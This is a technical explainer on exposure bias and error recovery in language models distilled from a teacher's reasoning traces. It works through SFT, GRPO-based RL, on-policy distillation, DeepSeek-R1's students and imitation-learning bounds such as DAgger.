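# Exposure bias and error recovery in models trained on another model's reasoning

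## How one model is trained on another model's reasoning

Large language models solve harder problems when they write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. A model can learn to produce good traces by copying those of a stronger model, or by attempting problems itself and receiving a reward whenever its final answer is correct. Copying is usually cheaper, and developers have built capable small models by copying alone.

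Training one model, the student, on reasoning written by another, the teacher, has a weakness, at least in theory. In use, the student has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, and the teacher's examples may contain nothing like those mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. It could lead to compounding error, in which one mistake leaves the student continuing text unlike its training examples, making further mistakes more likely.

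### A policy that reads its own output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in a prefix, meaning the question and everything written so far, and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer prefix. Researchers borrow a term from reinforcement learning and call such a model a policy: a rule that gives, for each situation, the probabilities of the possible actions. Here the situation is the prefix and the action is the next token. In the notation of Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, the prefix at position t is cₜ, and the student's probability of writing token a there is π(a | cₜ). The probability of a whole text is the product of these terms:

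p(y | x) = π(y₁ | c₁) × π(y₂ | c₂) × … × π(y_T | c_T)

where x is the question and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the text.

A token sampled at position 40 is part of the input at position 41 and every later position. In ordinary generation the model cannot delete it, so it can respond to a mistake only by writing more tokens, such as "wait, that is wrong", which change the prefix for the tokens that follow.

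### One sum, three kinds of training

Take a small problem. A café buys 7 boxes of 12 eggs and uses 29 eggs; how many are left? The right working is 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 29 = 55. Suppose that the student sometimes writes 74 for the product, and treat each number as a single token. (The probabilities below are invented for illustration.)

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the teacher solves the problem, and its text, "7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 29 = 55.", becomes the training example. The student writes nothing. At each position it receives the teacher's prefix, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the token that the teacher wrote next. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, give the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

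L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ, rᵢ | xᵢ)

where θ stands for the student's adjustable parameters, and xᵢ, rᵢ and yᵢ are the question, trace and answer of example i. Since the probability of a text is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If the student gives 84 a probability of 0.6 after "7 × 12 =", that term is −ln 0.6, about 0.51; at a probability of 0.99 it would be 0.01. The student thus gets a correction at every token, and the strongest ones where its own prediction was furthest off. But each correction concerns a prefix from the teacher's text. "7 × 12 = 74" is not among them, so the loss has no term for what to write after it.

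Logit distillation is a richer version that replaces the single next token with the teacher's probabilities for many candidate tokens, but the prefixes still come from the teacher. Real traces are much messier than the egg example, and Hwang and colleagues often found repeated checks and backtracking in the middle of them.

In reinforcement learning (RL) on final answers, the student writes the text. A program can check the result for mathematics and code, and Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the reward as 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. Suppose the student makes four attempts at the egg problem, and three end in 55 while one runs "7 × 12 = 74. 74 − 29 = 45." *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's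 reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Each correct attempt then scores about +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Apart from the terms that keep each update small, GRPO makes all the tokens of a correct attempt more likely and all the tokens of the wrong attempt less likely, including the subtraction, which the student carried out correctly from a wrong number. The reward doesn't identify 74 as the error, so the student needs many attempts for training to isolate it. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every score is zero and the student learns nothing from the group.

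On-policy distillation keeps the student's own text and has the teacher mark it. In the version that the AI company Thinking Machines describes in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the teacher reads the student's attempt and the student pays, at each token, a penalty of

log π_student(yₜ | cₜ) − log π_teacher(yₜ | cₜ)

whose average over the student's own samples is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution departs from the teacher's. If the student gave 74 a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the penalty is ln 300, about 5.7. The later token 45 costs almost nothing, because 45 is what any competent reader expects after "74 − 29 =". Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a real example about ice cubes in a frying pan: the penalties fall on the phrases that led the student astray, while the wrong final answer, predictable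 from what came before it, escapes.

How much the student learns about recovering from errors depends on the teacher's feedback. Song and Zheng explain that a teacher that scores only the token the student wrote can suppress a bad choice without identifying a good one, whereas matching the full distribution exposes every alternative. For example, a penalty on 74 does not identify 84 as the right answer. After "7 × 12 = 74." a good teacher might put high probability on a word that begins a correction, and matching its distribution would then teach the student to recover right after the error. Matching a teacher that would itself continue from 74 would not teach this. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead the student after a faulty prefix.

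### Who wrote the text, and what judged it

Training is on-policy when the student being trained generated the training text, and off-policy when the text came from another source. The terms refer only to the source of the text, which discussions of these methods often confuse with the source of the feedback on it.

| Method | Who writes the text | What judges it | Feedback to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
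| SFT on teacher traces | Teacher | Nothing; the text is the target | At every token |
| SFT on teacher traces with correct answers only | Teacher | An answer check, before training starts | At every token |
| RL on final answers | Student | An answer check | Once per attempt |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher | At every token |

In the second row, a reward has shaped the training text, because traces that failed were discarded, but the student has not trained on any of its own text. The distinction matters when an experiment compares plain SFT with RL, because that changes both who writes the training text and how it is judged. If the RL model is better at repairing its mistakes, either change could be the reason.

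Strictly, text is on-policy only if the current version of the student wrote it. Song and Zheng count text from an earlier version as off-policy, even if a teacher rescores it. They reserve "offline" for learning from a fixed collection, whoever wrote it. In practice, the definition is applied more loosely. In DeepSeek's RL runs, the model wrote 8,192 attempts at a time, which the trainers split into 16 batches with one update each, so by the last batch the model had been updated fifteen times since it wrote the attempts. On-policy is therefore a matter of degree, though text from a model fifteen small updates old is still much closer to on-policy than text from a different model.

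### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The standard example of a copying student comes from the same DeepSeek report. DeepSeek first applied RL directly to a large base model, one trained only to predict general text, with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to a format. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of American competition mathematics problems, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced traces that were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages, starting with a small set of readable example traces, followed by RL, SFT and more RL.

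To train the student models, DeepSeek generated several traces per problem with a partly trained version of R1, removed some that were hard to read, and kept only those with correct answers. This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other subjects. The mathematical samples averaged about 6,000 tokens. A trace that contained an error and its correction could pass the filter, because DeepSeek checked the answer and not each step. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, for two or three passes over this data. It did not train these models with RL, although *DeepSeek-R1* notes that doing so could substantially improve their performance.

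DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could do as well if it was trained by RL instead of on a larger model's reasoning. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model by RL on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Test | 32B model distilled from R1 | 32B model trained directly by RL |
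|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 |

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distilling a stronger model into a smaller one works very well, while RL on the smaller model needs enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. It also concludes that going beyond existing abilities may require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. These conclusions are compatible because the student copied traces from an RL-trained model with 671 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as its own. The comparison is therefore between a small model's own practice and copying the results of a much larger model's practice, which makes it poor evidence that copying teaches more than practice when the source of knowledge is equal.

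Whether distillation or RL produces the better model seems to depend on the training recipe and the test. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a stronger RL-trained model on the same base, DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, beat the R1-distilled model on three mathematics sets, averaging 93.6% against 91.4%. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found the opposite order with a different student, the base model fine-tuned on fewer than 1,000 R1 solutions to past AIME problems. This student outperformed RL-trained models that had used tens of thousands of problems, including the DAPO model. Its training solutions were unfiltered, and R1's accuracy on those problems was 85.4%, so roughly one solution in seven ended in a wrong answer.

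None of these scores measures recovery. A student that solves 72.6% of AIME problems, continuing long traces from its own prefixes, clearly does not fail at the first unfamiliar token. But accuracy on final answers doesn't show whether it notices and repairs its mistakes or simply makes few of them.

### What newer recipes do

Developers often start building their strongest open models by copying, but they no longer rely on copying alone. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a set of specialist models, each by SFT and then by RL in its own domain, and merged them into one student by on-policy distillation. The distillation step entirely replaced the mixed RL stage of the previous generation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence with twelve specialist teachers, after general stages of SFT and RL. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how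 Reflection built its open model Beam by training two experts, with a short SFT stage and then large-scale RL, and merging them by on-policy distillation. The RL generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks.

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a smaller model for long tasks. During training, each problem goes to the teacher for its domain, which scores the student's own attempt and doesn't write a reference solution. The first stage is still off-policy, since the student starts from a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint.

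*Limite 1B* (2026) relies more on copying the teacher. Its developers began with logit distillation on a teacher's solutions, using the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, and later alternated short rounds of SFT with RL. They found that SFT taught the model new information but could pull it away from the text it would naturally write, so they averaged the model's parameters from before and after each SFT round.

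By the time it is released, a model of this kind has encountered many of its own mistakes, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what copying alone can do. To test whether a student can recover from its own mistakes without having practised on them, one needs students like those of R1, which were released without further training after learning from the teacher's traces. Thinking Machines holds that a student must learn to recover from its own mistakes or it will drift further and further from its training examples. In the worst case, imitation errors can grow with the square of the text's length. But a student trained only on "7 × 12 = 84" still assigns probabilities to the next token after "7 × 12 = 74", and it may go on to subtract 29 or it may stop and check.

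## Why small copying errors can grow with length, and when they do not

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that copying errors can grow with the square of the length. Their result comes from research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving from recordings of an expert. Training a student on a teacher's reasoning traces is imitation learning, with the teacher as the expert and tokens as the actions. Quadratic growth is an upper limit, and how close a real student comes to it depends mostly on what the student does after a mistake.

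### Where the square comes from

Suppose a run of the task lasts T steps. At each step the student sees a situation (for text, the prefix), takes an action and receives a penalty between 0 and 1. Its error rate e is the share of situations in the expert's own runs where it would choose a different action from the expert. Supervised training lowers e, and a test on held-out expert runs measures it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the theorem that a student with error rate e receives a total penalty over the whole run at most T²e higher than the expert's.

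The derivation is short if the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation. Call a departure from the expert's action a slip. Until its first slip, the student has acted exactly as the expert would have, so every situation it has met also belongs to the expert's runs. The measured error rate therefore applies, and the chance of at least one slip in T steps is at most T × e. After the slip, the student may be in a situation that no expert run contains. The error rate gives no information about its behaviour there, so the worst case is that it pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the chance of a slip by the most that a slip can cost gives

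extra cost ≤ (T × e) × T = T²e

The limit grows with the square of the run's length T because a longer run has more chances for an error and more steps that an early error can spoil. If errors are equally likely at every step, the average error has half of the run left to spoil, and the limit drops to about T²e/2. The limit reaches the full T²e only if the errors fall at the very start.

### A student that slips, with and without a way back

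A two-state model shows how much error growth depends on recovery. The student is either on course or off course. At each step, it slips with probability 0.001 if it is on course, and returns with some fixed probability if it is off course.

If a student model has a 0.001 chance of going off course at each step and never returns, its chance of still being on course after t steps is 0.999 to the power t. The expected number of steps off course is then about 4.9 in a run of 100 and about 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains this quadratic growth with the same sum. If e is the chance of an error at each step, the first error comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), and a student that never recovers loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps of a T-step run.

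If the student instead has a 0.2 probability of returning at each step off course, an average excursion lasts five steps, whatever the length of the run. The total number of steps off course is then roughly the number of slips times five, so it only doubles when the length doubles, from about 0.5 in 100 steps to about 1 in 200.

| Steps in the run | Steps off course, no return | Steps off course, 0.2 chance of return | Upper limit (T²e, or T if smaller) |
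|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 5.0 | 1,000 |
| 6,000 | 5,003 | 30 | 6,000 |

The last row uses the average length, in tokens, of the mathematical samples on which DeepSeek trained R1's students. At that length, the number of bad steps no longer grows quadratically when the student never recovers, because most of the steps are already bad and a run of 6,000 steps can't contain more than 6,000 bad ones.

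A very small chance of return hardly helps. Ross and Bagnell's bound has a close match in an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which a student learns to predict the next item of a sequence with the correct previous item as its input, and then has to run on its own predictions. Ross and colleagues quote the resulting number of mistakes:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / 4e + 1/2

The two-state model gives the same formula if the chance of returning equals the chance of slipping. With e = 0.001, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200, almost as many as if the student never returned. The ability to return substantially reduces mistakes only if the student usually returns well before the run ends.

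The model assumes that the chance of recovering from an error stays constant. This simplification matters for reasoning, because a student may be less likely to recover after building ten lines of algebra on a wrong number than just after writing it.

### LeCun's argument about long outputs

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a related argument about language models. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an n-token answer is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially with length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists a 2023 talk by LeCun among works speculating that such error growth is a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

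In the two-state model, the chance that the student has never slipped after n tokens is (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.001, this chance is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and 0.25% for 6,000. If the student cannot recover from a slip, this is also its chance of being on course at the end. If it has a 0.2 chance of recovering at each token, the chance of being on course at the end settles at 0.2/0.201, or 99.5%, however long the text becomes. LeCun's formula correctly gives the chance of a text without any slip, but a correct final answer requires such a text only if slips are permanent.

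A defender of the formula could define e as the rate of fatal errors only, meaning tokens after which no correct answer can follow. The exponential decline then holds whenever that rate is constant, but the rate may be far lower than that of ordinary errors. If one error in a hundred is fatal, the fatal rate in the example is 1 in 100,000, and 94% of 6,000-token texts have no fatal error. At 100,000 tokens, that share falls to 37%. The argument therefore still has some weight for extremely long outputs, where even rare fatal errors add up.

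R1's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME. If its attempts ran to 6,000 tokens, that score would imply about one fatal error, meaning one the model doesn't recover from, per 19,000 tokens. Ordinary slips could be much more frequent.

LeCun's formula has no squared term because it concerns only whether the whole answer is right. When a task has a single grade at the end, a slip can add at most 1 to the loss, however many steps follow it. The 2010 bound then shrinks from T²e to Te. For 100 steps at an error rate of 0.001, that bound allows a loss of at most 0.1, and LeCun's formula gives 0.095. The two nearly agree for short texts, where the loss grows linearly with length. Quadratic growth requires a penalty at every step, as when a driving model is penalized for each second the car is off the road.

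### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a training method that gives the student lessons in the situations it actually reaches. They named it DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation, and it works in a loop:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first student trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The student performs the task, mistakes included.
3. For every situation that the student reached, the expert supplies the action that it would take there.
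4. The trainer adds these labelled situations to all the earlier data and trains a new student on the whole collection.
5. The trainer repeats steps 2 to 4 and finally keeps the student that does best in validation.

If a student writes "7 × 12 = 74", the expert's label is whatever the expert would write next, perhaps the start of a correction. In an optional variant, the expert acts in place of the student for part of each run in step 2, and that part shrinks every round. Otherwise, early students fill the data with situations that better students never meet.

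One test of DAgger used the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human driver as the expert and a student that steered by a linear function of the image's pixels. A student that only copied the human did not improve with more laps of data. The laps were much alike and contained no examples of getting back from the edge of the track. With DAgger and one lap of data per round, the student no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The copying student often got stuck against an obstacle, a position that appeared in none of the demonstrations. Students trained with DAgger learned to get free, and travelled about 3,000 units in stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

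In a third test, which was closer to text, the student read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. A student trained with the correct previous letter got 83.6% of letters right, one that ignored the previous letter got 82%, and one trained with DAgger got 85.5%. The gain from DAgger was small, and only a small part of the student's input came from its own earlier output. After the question, a language model's input consists entirely of its own earlier output.

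An algorithm of this kind has no regret if, over many rounds, the average loss of the students it produces falls to that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all the data collected so far has this property if the loss is bounded and strongly convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with no flat parts. Each student's loss is measured on the situations that student reached, so if the average is low, at least one student must do well on its own situations and not only on the expert's. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a number of rounds proportional to T is enough to find a student whose loss on its own situations exceeds that of the best policy in hindsight by at most order 1/T.

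A student that usually agrees with the expert can still have a high total cost, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Ross and colleagues bound this harm with a constant u, which is the most that a single student action can add to the total cost if the expert acts for the rest of the run, compared with the expert acting throughout. In driving, u is small if the expert can get back onto the road within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if the action sends the car over a cliff.

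The constant enters the bound through a series of imaginary runs. The expert acts throughout in one of them, the student takes over the opening step in the next, then the opening two steps, and so on until the student acts throughout. Each run differs from its neighbour by one student action, which adds nothing if it matches the expert's and at most u if it does not. Over T steps, a student with error rate e on its own situations therefore pays at most

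u × T × e

more than the expert. For DAgger, e becomes the loss of the best policy in hindsight, and a constant joins the total.

This bound is linear in T whenever u does not grow with T. The term u describes how well the expert recovers in the given task, and the student benefits only because the labels in step 3 teach it to act like the expert after a slip. The guarantee also depends on the best policy in hindsight, so e stays high if the student's class of policies is too limited to copy the expert in all the situations collected. The guarantee does not carry over directly to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters.

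### Tasks in which the expert's advice comes too late

Rajaraman and colleagues studied the best performance any learner could achieve from n expert runs of T steps each, in a setting with |S| distinct situations. The right action in a situation may differ from one step to the next, so the learner has to learn each step separately. They proved that simply copying a deterministic expert falls short of the expert's performance by at most the order of |S|T²/n, and that every learner has some task on which its shortfall is at least of that order. This remains true even if the learner can perform n runs of its own and ask the expert what to do at every step, which is the kind of access DAgger needs.

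The proof uses a task in which the student faces a random situation at each step. Most of these situations are rare, each with a probability of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of demonstrations. The demonstrations miss a given rare situation at a given step about 37% of the time, and the student then has to guess. The expert's action leads to another random situation, but a wrong action leads to a dead end, where the student collects no reward for the rest of the run.

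Asking the expert is useless in the dead end, because no action there matters. To gather information, a learner has to stay out of the dead end, and it can do that only by following the expert's advice at every step. It then collects only ordinary demonstrations. This result is consistent with DAgger's guarantee. One slip here can add up to T to the total loss even if the expert takes over, so u is of the order of T, and u × T × e is again T²e. The proof rules out a method that removes quadratic growth on every task, including tasks where recovery is impossible.

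It is also stronger than the example that Ross and Bagnell gave in 2010. On their task, a student with error rate e can accumulate errors that grow quadratically with length, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a student trained on a single expert run would make no errors there.

The worst-case shortfall grows more slowly with length when the learner knows how actions change the situation. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that adding this knowledge to the demonstrations reduces the growth from T² to T^1.5, so doubling the length multiplies the shortfall by about 2.8 instead of 4. The learner copies the expert wherever it has a demonstration. Elsewhere, it chooses actions so that the situations it reaches later occur about as often as they do in a held-out part of the demonstrations.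 The paper compares this to a driver who has left the road and can only get back by knowing how the car will respond. It also proves that no learner can improve on T^1.5 in general when there are three or more situations.

The same paper compares the worst cases of imitation and reinforcement learning. With n runs, the shortfall of imitation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while that of learning from rewards shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n and grows with the number of available actions. It concludes that a good teacher is much more valuable than local reward signals. The comparison concerns learners that start with no knowledge of the task, unlike a pretrained language model, but it shows that the theory of compounding errors is not a general argument for rewards over copying.

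### When copying alone avoids the growth

The classical derivation multiplies an error rate per step by the number of steps, T, to bound the chance of a slip anywhere in the run. Foster and colleagues work directly with that chance, p. The student's shortfall is at most R × p, where R is the most reward a run can earn. R is 1 for a task with a single grade at the end and up to T for a task with a reward at every step.

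This matters because p can be much smaller than T × e. Suppose two students both have runs of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, so the classical bound is the same for both. If the first student makes a single error in one out of every ten runs, its p is 0.1. If the second gets every step wrong in one run out of a thousand and makes no other errors, its p is only 0.001.

For a deterministic expert, the chance p that the student and expert would differ anywhere in a run is the same on the expert's runs as on the student's, because a run without a slip is the same run in both cases. A low p on the expert's data therefore means an equally low p on the student's own runs, with no extra factor for length.

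Ordinary SFT controls p through its loss, which theorists call log loss. Summed over a run, it fits the distribution of whole runs and not only of single steps. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall is no more than

8R × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies among which training can choose. T does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.014, for runs of 100 steps and of 10,000 alike.

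The result depends on these assumptions:

- The expert's policy is one of the candidates, so the student is able to copy it exactly. Theorists call this realizability.
- The demonstrations are complete runs, drawn independently from the expert on the same task that the student will face.
- The number of candidates does not grow with the length of the run, as is typical when one set of parameters serves every step.
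- Training finds the candidate with the lowest log loss. If it only comes close, the remaining gap adds a further term, which also does not grow with length.

How the shortfall grows with length then depends on the rewards and on whether the steps share parameters:

| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One grade at the end | No growth | Linear |
| Reward at every step | Linear | Quadratic |

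Rajaraman and colleagues studied the case in the bottom right cell in 2020, so the two results do not conflict. In the bottom left cell, asking the expert brings no general improvement. Foster and colleagues construct a task in which a single slip reduces performance by at most 1, and show that every learner, with or without queries, falls short by an amount proportional to T/n.

**Experts that act at random.** A language model used as a teacher normally samples its text, so it is not deterministic. For such experts the main term of the bound is of the order of

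√(σ² × ln|Π| / n)

where σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its reward and can never exceed R². With one grade at the end there is still no growth with length. But the error now shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T². It grows only linearly if no single action, good or bad, changes the expert's expected total by more than a constant, a condition very close to a small u.

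Asking the expert during training can have a benefit that doesn't depend on the task's length, because learning to recover from an error can be easier than learning not to make one. Foster and colleagues show this with a two-step task, which they call somewhat contrived. The expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern, but the right reply to any first move is simple. A student that only copies has to master the first move, and needs more demonstrations as the pattern becomes more complicated. A student trained by DAgger can play the first move badly and learn the reply, which takes very few runs.

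In the experiments, students trained with log loss had the same architecture as their experts, so they could in principle copy them exactly. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, the shortfall barely changed as the length increased from 50 to 500 steps, though it fell slightly in Beamrider. In a simple car game, it rose slightly with length.

The fourth task was the only one in the paper that resembled text. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had to complete strings of brackets so that every open bracket closed in the right order, after learning from another transformer's strings. Here the shortfall did grow with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because longer strings need a more complex expert, which is harder to learn. They show that the size of the expert's weights, on a measure theorists use as a stand-in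 for complexity, grew with length. The explanation is plausible, but this evidence for it is indirect.

The older game experiments do not contradict the theorem. Their linear students probably could not have copied the human driver or the planner exactly, and they were trained with losses other than the theorem's. Foster and colleagues note that experiments that favour querying the expert typically do not separate the effect of querying from the effect of the loss.

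### Which assumptions hold for text

In text, the effect of an action is fully known, because the new prefix is the old one with a token added. The bound that grows as T^1.5 therefore applies to text. But it also depends on the number of possible situations, which is too large for the bound to give a usable figure for a language model. Even a vocabulary of two tokens allows more than 10³⁰ different texts of 100 tokens.

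A kart that regains the track is back where the expert drove, but a model that has written "7 × 12 = 74" still has the mistake in its prefix. If it was trained only on clean solutions, it can't return to a situation from the teacher's examples. It can still correct the product and continue from the right number. For the final answer, the model has recovered if a correct ending is about as likely as it was before the slip, which is possible even with a corrected mistake in the prefix.

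Most slips in a reasoning trace should then do little harm, at least if a capable teacher continues from them. Suppose that the teacher would finish the egg problem correctly in 98% of attempts from a clean prefix and in 95% after the wrong product. The slip lowers the chance of success by 0.03. The constant u, however, is the largest drop that any single slip can cause. A model writing text can always give a wrong answer and end the response, which leaves no chance of correction. If the response gets a single grade at the end, u is therefore close to 1 for almost any reasoning task, and the bound based on it is no better than Te. The average drop would be more informative, but the theorem does not use it.

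The conditions for the log-loss result are a mixed fit for students like those of R1:

| Condition | Students trained on R1's traces |
|---|---|
| One bounded reward for the run | Holds when only the final answer counts |
| Same parameters at every step | Holds for transformers |
| Demonstrations from the same task | Holds only as far as new questions resemble the training questions |
| Student able to copy the expert exactly | Doubtful, since the students had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and R1 had 671 billion |
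| Few candidate policies for the number of traces | Fails if one counts every possible setting of the parameters |

The last condition fails by a wide margin. A network with 1.5 billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that, with DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, even the formula for deterministic experts gives an upper bound of more than 160,000 on a loss that cannot exceed 1. Neural networks usually learn far better than such counts suggest, so the theorem is useful mainly because T does not appear in its bound.

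The student's limited capacity is a more serious concern, because it can make length matter again. Foster and colleagues extend their result to students that cannot copy the expert exactly by adding a term for the mismatch between the student's and the expert's distributions over whole texts. If the student is slightly wrong about every token and no amount of data can fix this, that term can grow in proportion to the length.

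Foster and colleagues apply their theorem to language models. They expect any growth of errors in practice to come from difficulty in learning the teacher's distribution, due to the architecture, data or optimisation, rather than from next-token prediction itself. Only measurements on language models can settle this. The "expert" in this application is whatever process produced the training texts, including any filter for correct answers. If the teacher's traces contain mistakes and repairs, a student that matches their distribution will reproduce the repairs as well as the mistakes.

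Under the theorem's conditions, a student trained with log loss rarely makes mistakes that its teacher never makes, but the theorem does not guarantee any minimum chance of recovering from one. A student could therefore match its teacher's score and still be unable to recover from the few mistakes that only it makes. DAgger addresses this problem by asking the expert for the next action after the student's mistake, and later methods for language models do the same with a teacher model as the expert.

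## Exposure bias in text generation: what was claimed and what was measured

Any student trained only on a teacher's traces has exposure bias, because it trains on the teacher's prefixes but continues its own when it generates text. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. The first measurements used small models that wrote encyclopedia text, and newer measurements use reasoning traces thousands of tokens long.

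### What counts as exposure bias

To measure the harm, an experimenter can keep the student and the questions fixed and change only who wrote the prefix. Let E_teacher be the student's average error in predicting the next token after a teacher's prefix of a given length, and E_own its average error after a prefix of the same length that it wrote itself. The harm is then the ratio

E_own / E_teacher

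A ratio of 1 means the student does as well on its own text as on the teacher's. Errors compound only if the ratio rises as the prefix gets longer; a constant ratio above 1 is not enough.

In the egg problem, exposure bias would mean that the student subtracts 29 correctly after "7 × 12 = 84" but writes something senseless after "7 × 12 = 74", because no training example contained a wrong product. Flaws other than exposure bias can lead to the same wrong answer.

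A student may be too small to carry out the teacher's steps. It then gets the product wrong even after the teacher's "7 × 12 =", which raises E_teacher as well as E_own. The test questions may also differ from those in training. A student trained only on shopping sums may fail at compound interest whether it or the teacher writes the opening lines.

A third problem, in which the model treats its earlier text as evidence of the writer's competence, is harder to separate from exposure bias. In much training text, one mistake makes another more likely, as in a weak pupil's homework, so a model that predicts the most likely continuation may follow three wrong sums with a fourth. Such a prefix is familiar to the model. Training on more text with uncorrected mistakes would reduce unfamiliarity but could strengthen this tendency.

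### The original claim and its first remedies

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described the mismatch and the compounding errors it could cause in recurrent networks, which researchers used for text before transformers.

Their remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly gives the model either the correct previous token or its own prediction for each token during training. The share of its own predictions starts low and rises as the model improves. The training target stays the same either way. If the student predicts 74 instead of the correct product, 84, scheduled sampling still trains it to continue with the teacher's "84 − 29 = 55". In DAgger, an expert would instead supply a continuation that fits the wrong product.

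Bengio and colleagues tested the method on image captions, which they scored by their overlap with human captions (the BLEU-4 measure):

| Previous word during training | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Always the correct one | 28.8 |
| Increasingly the model's own | 30.6 |
| Increasingly a random word | 29.2 |
| Always the model's own | 11.2 |

Random words contain no information about the model's own mistakes, yet they produced 0.4 of the 1.8 points gained. Part of the gain therefore probably came from noise in the training data, which can make a model rely less on details of its examples. Scheduled sampling also improved a model that parsed sentences, but Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether it had reduced the mismatch or had only reduced overfitting to a small training set. A model that always trained on its own words learned the task badly because its early predictions were close to random.

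Later papers usually credit the term "exposure bias" to Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their method, MIXER, began with 20 or 25 passes of ordinary training and then phased in REINFORCE, an RL algorithm that rewarded whole texts written by the model according to a score such as BLEU. MIXER changed both the source of the training text and the feedback on it, so we can't tell from better scores alone how much harm exposure bias had done.

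### A small gap that did not widen

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured exposure bias directly. The researchers trained a transformer on about 50 million words of Wikipedia and gave it the opening of an article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 words written by either a human or the model. The model then wrote 20 more words, and the researchers divided the quality score after human prefixes by the score after the model's own. The ratio was between 0.998 and 1.008 on five automatic measures of quality and variety. Human raters, scoring from 0 to 5, also saw little difference in quality, with scores of 3.74 against 3.72 for the shortest prefixes and 3.61 against 3.59 for the longest.

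These scores do not show whether the model predicted the right next word, because that requires knowing the true probabilities. He et al. therefore treated the probabilities of a 16-layer transformer as the true ones and trained a 4-layer transformer on text it generated, making the two models in effect a teacher and a student. The student's error was between 0.1% and 2.7% higher on its own prefixes than on the teacher's, with no upward trend with length. Shuffling the words of the teacher's prefix raised the error by almost 90%, so the measure could detect damage.

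He and colleagues also had models continue from shuffled prefixes, and found that the damage shrank as the model wrote more. They called this effect self-recovery and suggested that it stops errors from accumulating. In the two-state model, this means the student has a good chance of returning to its course, but returning to ordinary prose is much easier than returning to a correct calculation. After a prefix of random words, one model soon wrote grammatical sentences again, including one about a politician who had died "of mild cancer of the left foot". A student that recovered from a multiplication error in this way would continue with fluent arithmetic but still get the wrong answer.

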